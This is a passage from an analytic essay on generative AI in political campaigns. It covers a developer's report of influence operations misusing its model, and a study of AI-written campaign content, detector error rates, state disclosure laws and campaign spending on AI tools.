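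Organised deception may be easier for a developer to find. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company already prohibited this, so the ban had not deterred them. But a developer can compare the requests behind a hundred accounts that look unrelated to everyone else, and it is more suspicious for one customer to direct them all than to ask for a single honest letter. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid this monitoring.

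People outside the companies have to work from what campaigns publish. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. A commercial detector flagged 7.5% of the website text samples as wholly or partly AI-written. Only one website acknowledged using AI, in a sentence that did not specify which parts were AI-made. The researchers also checked 505 X posts with images that their software had flagged and found no labels.

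The image results deserve more caution than the text results. The researchers first tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made according to an earlier study. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 that were not AI-made, or roughly one in ten (5.2% of all the pictures). It then flagged 6.1% of the campaigns' images. By the formula above, false alarms alone could produce a figure that high, so some of the 505 unlabelled images may have needed no label.

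Candidates who left out the labels also did not necessarily break the law. Nearly all the state laws passed by 2025 covered only deceptive content, so a candidate who used a chatbot to write a policy page usually did not have to disclose it. Few will disclose it voluntarily. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Dempsey in which voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing that their material was made with AI.

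Across all races, candidates covered by a state law used about as much detectable AI content as other candidates. Among federal candidates, those covered by a law used slightly less than those who weren't, and among state and local candidates there was no clear difference. The researchers warn that even the federal result does not prove that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

Their most useful finding for a ban on AI agents concerns the 129 candidates who had reported spending money on AI tools. The detectors found no AI-written text in about half of these candidates' material. The most common purchases included Prompt.io and Calltime AI. Most of the tools were for reaching voters or organising the campaign, which need not leave AI-written text on a website. A text detector would also miss an agent that decided whom to phone or reallocated the advertising budget every night, but it might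 flag a candidate who had only asked a chatbot to tidy up her biography.

Gueorguieva and colleagues recommend that campaigns itemise their spending on AI and report what they used the AI for. This would reveal whether a campaign had paid for an agent to manage its budget. But a campaign that used a free chatbot, or hired a consultant who used one, might have nothing to report.
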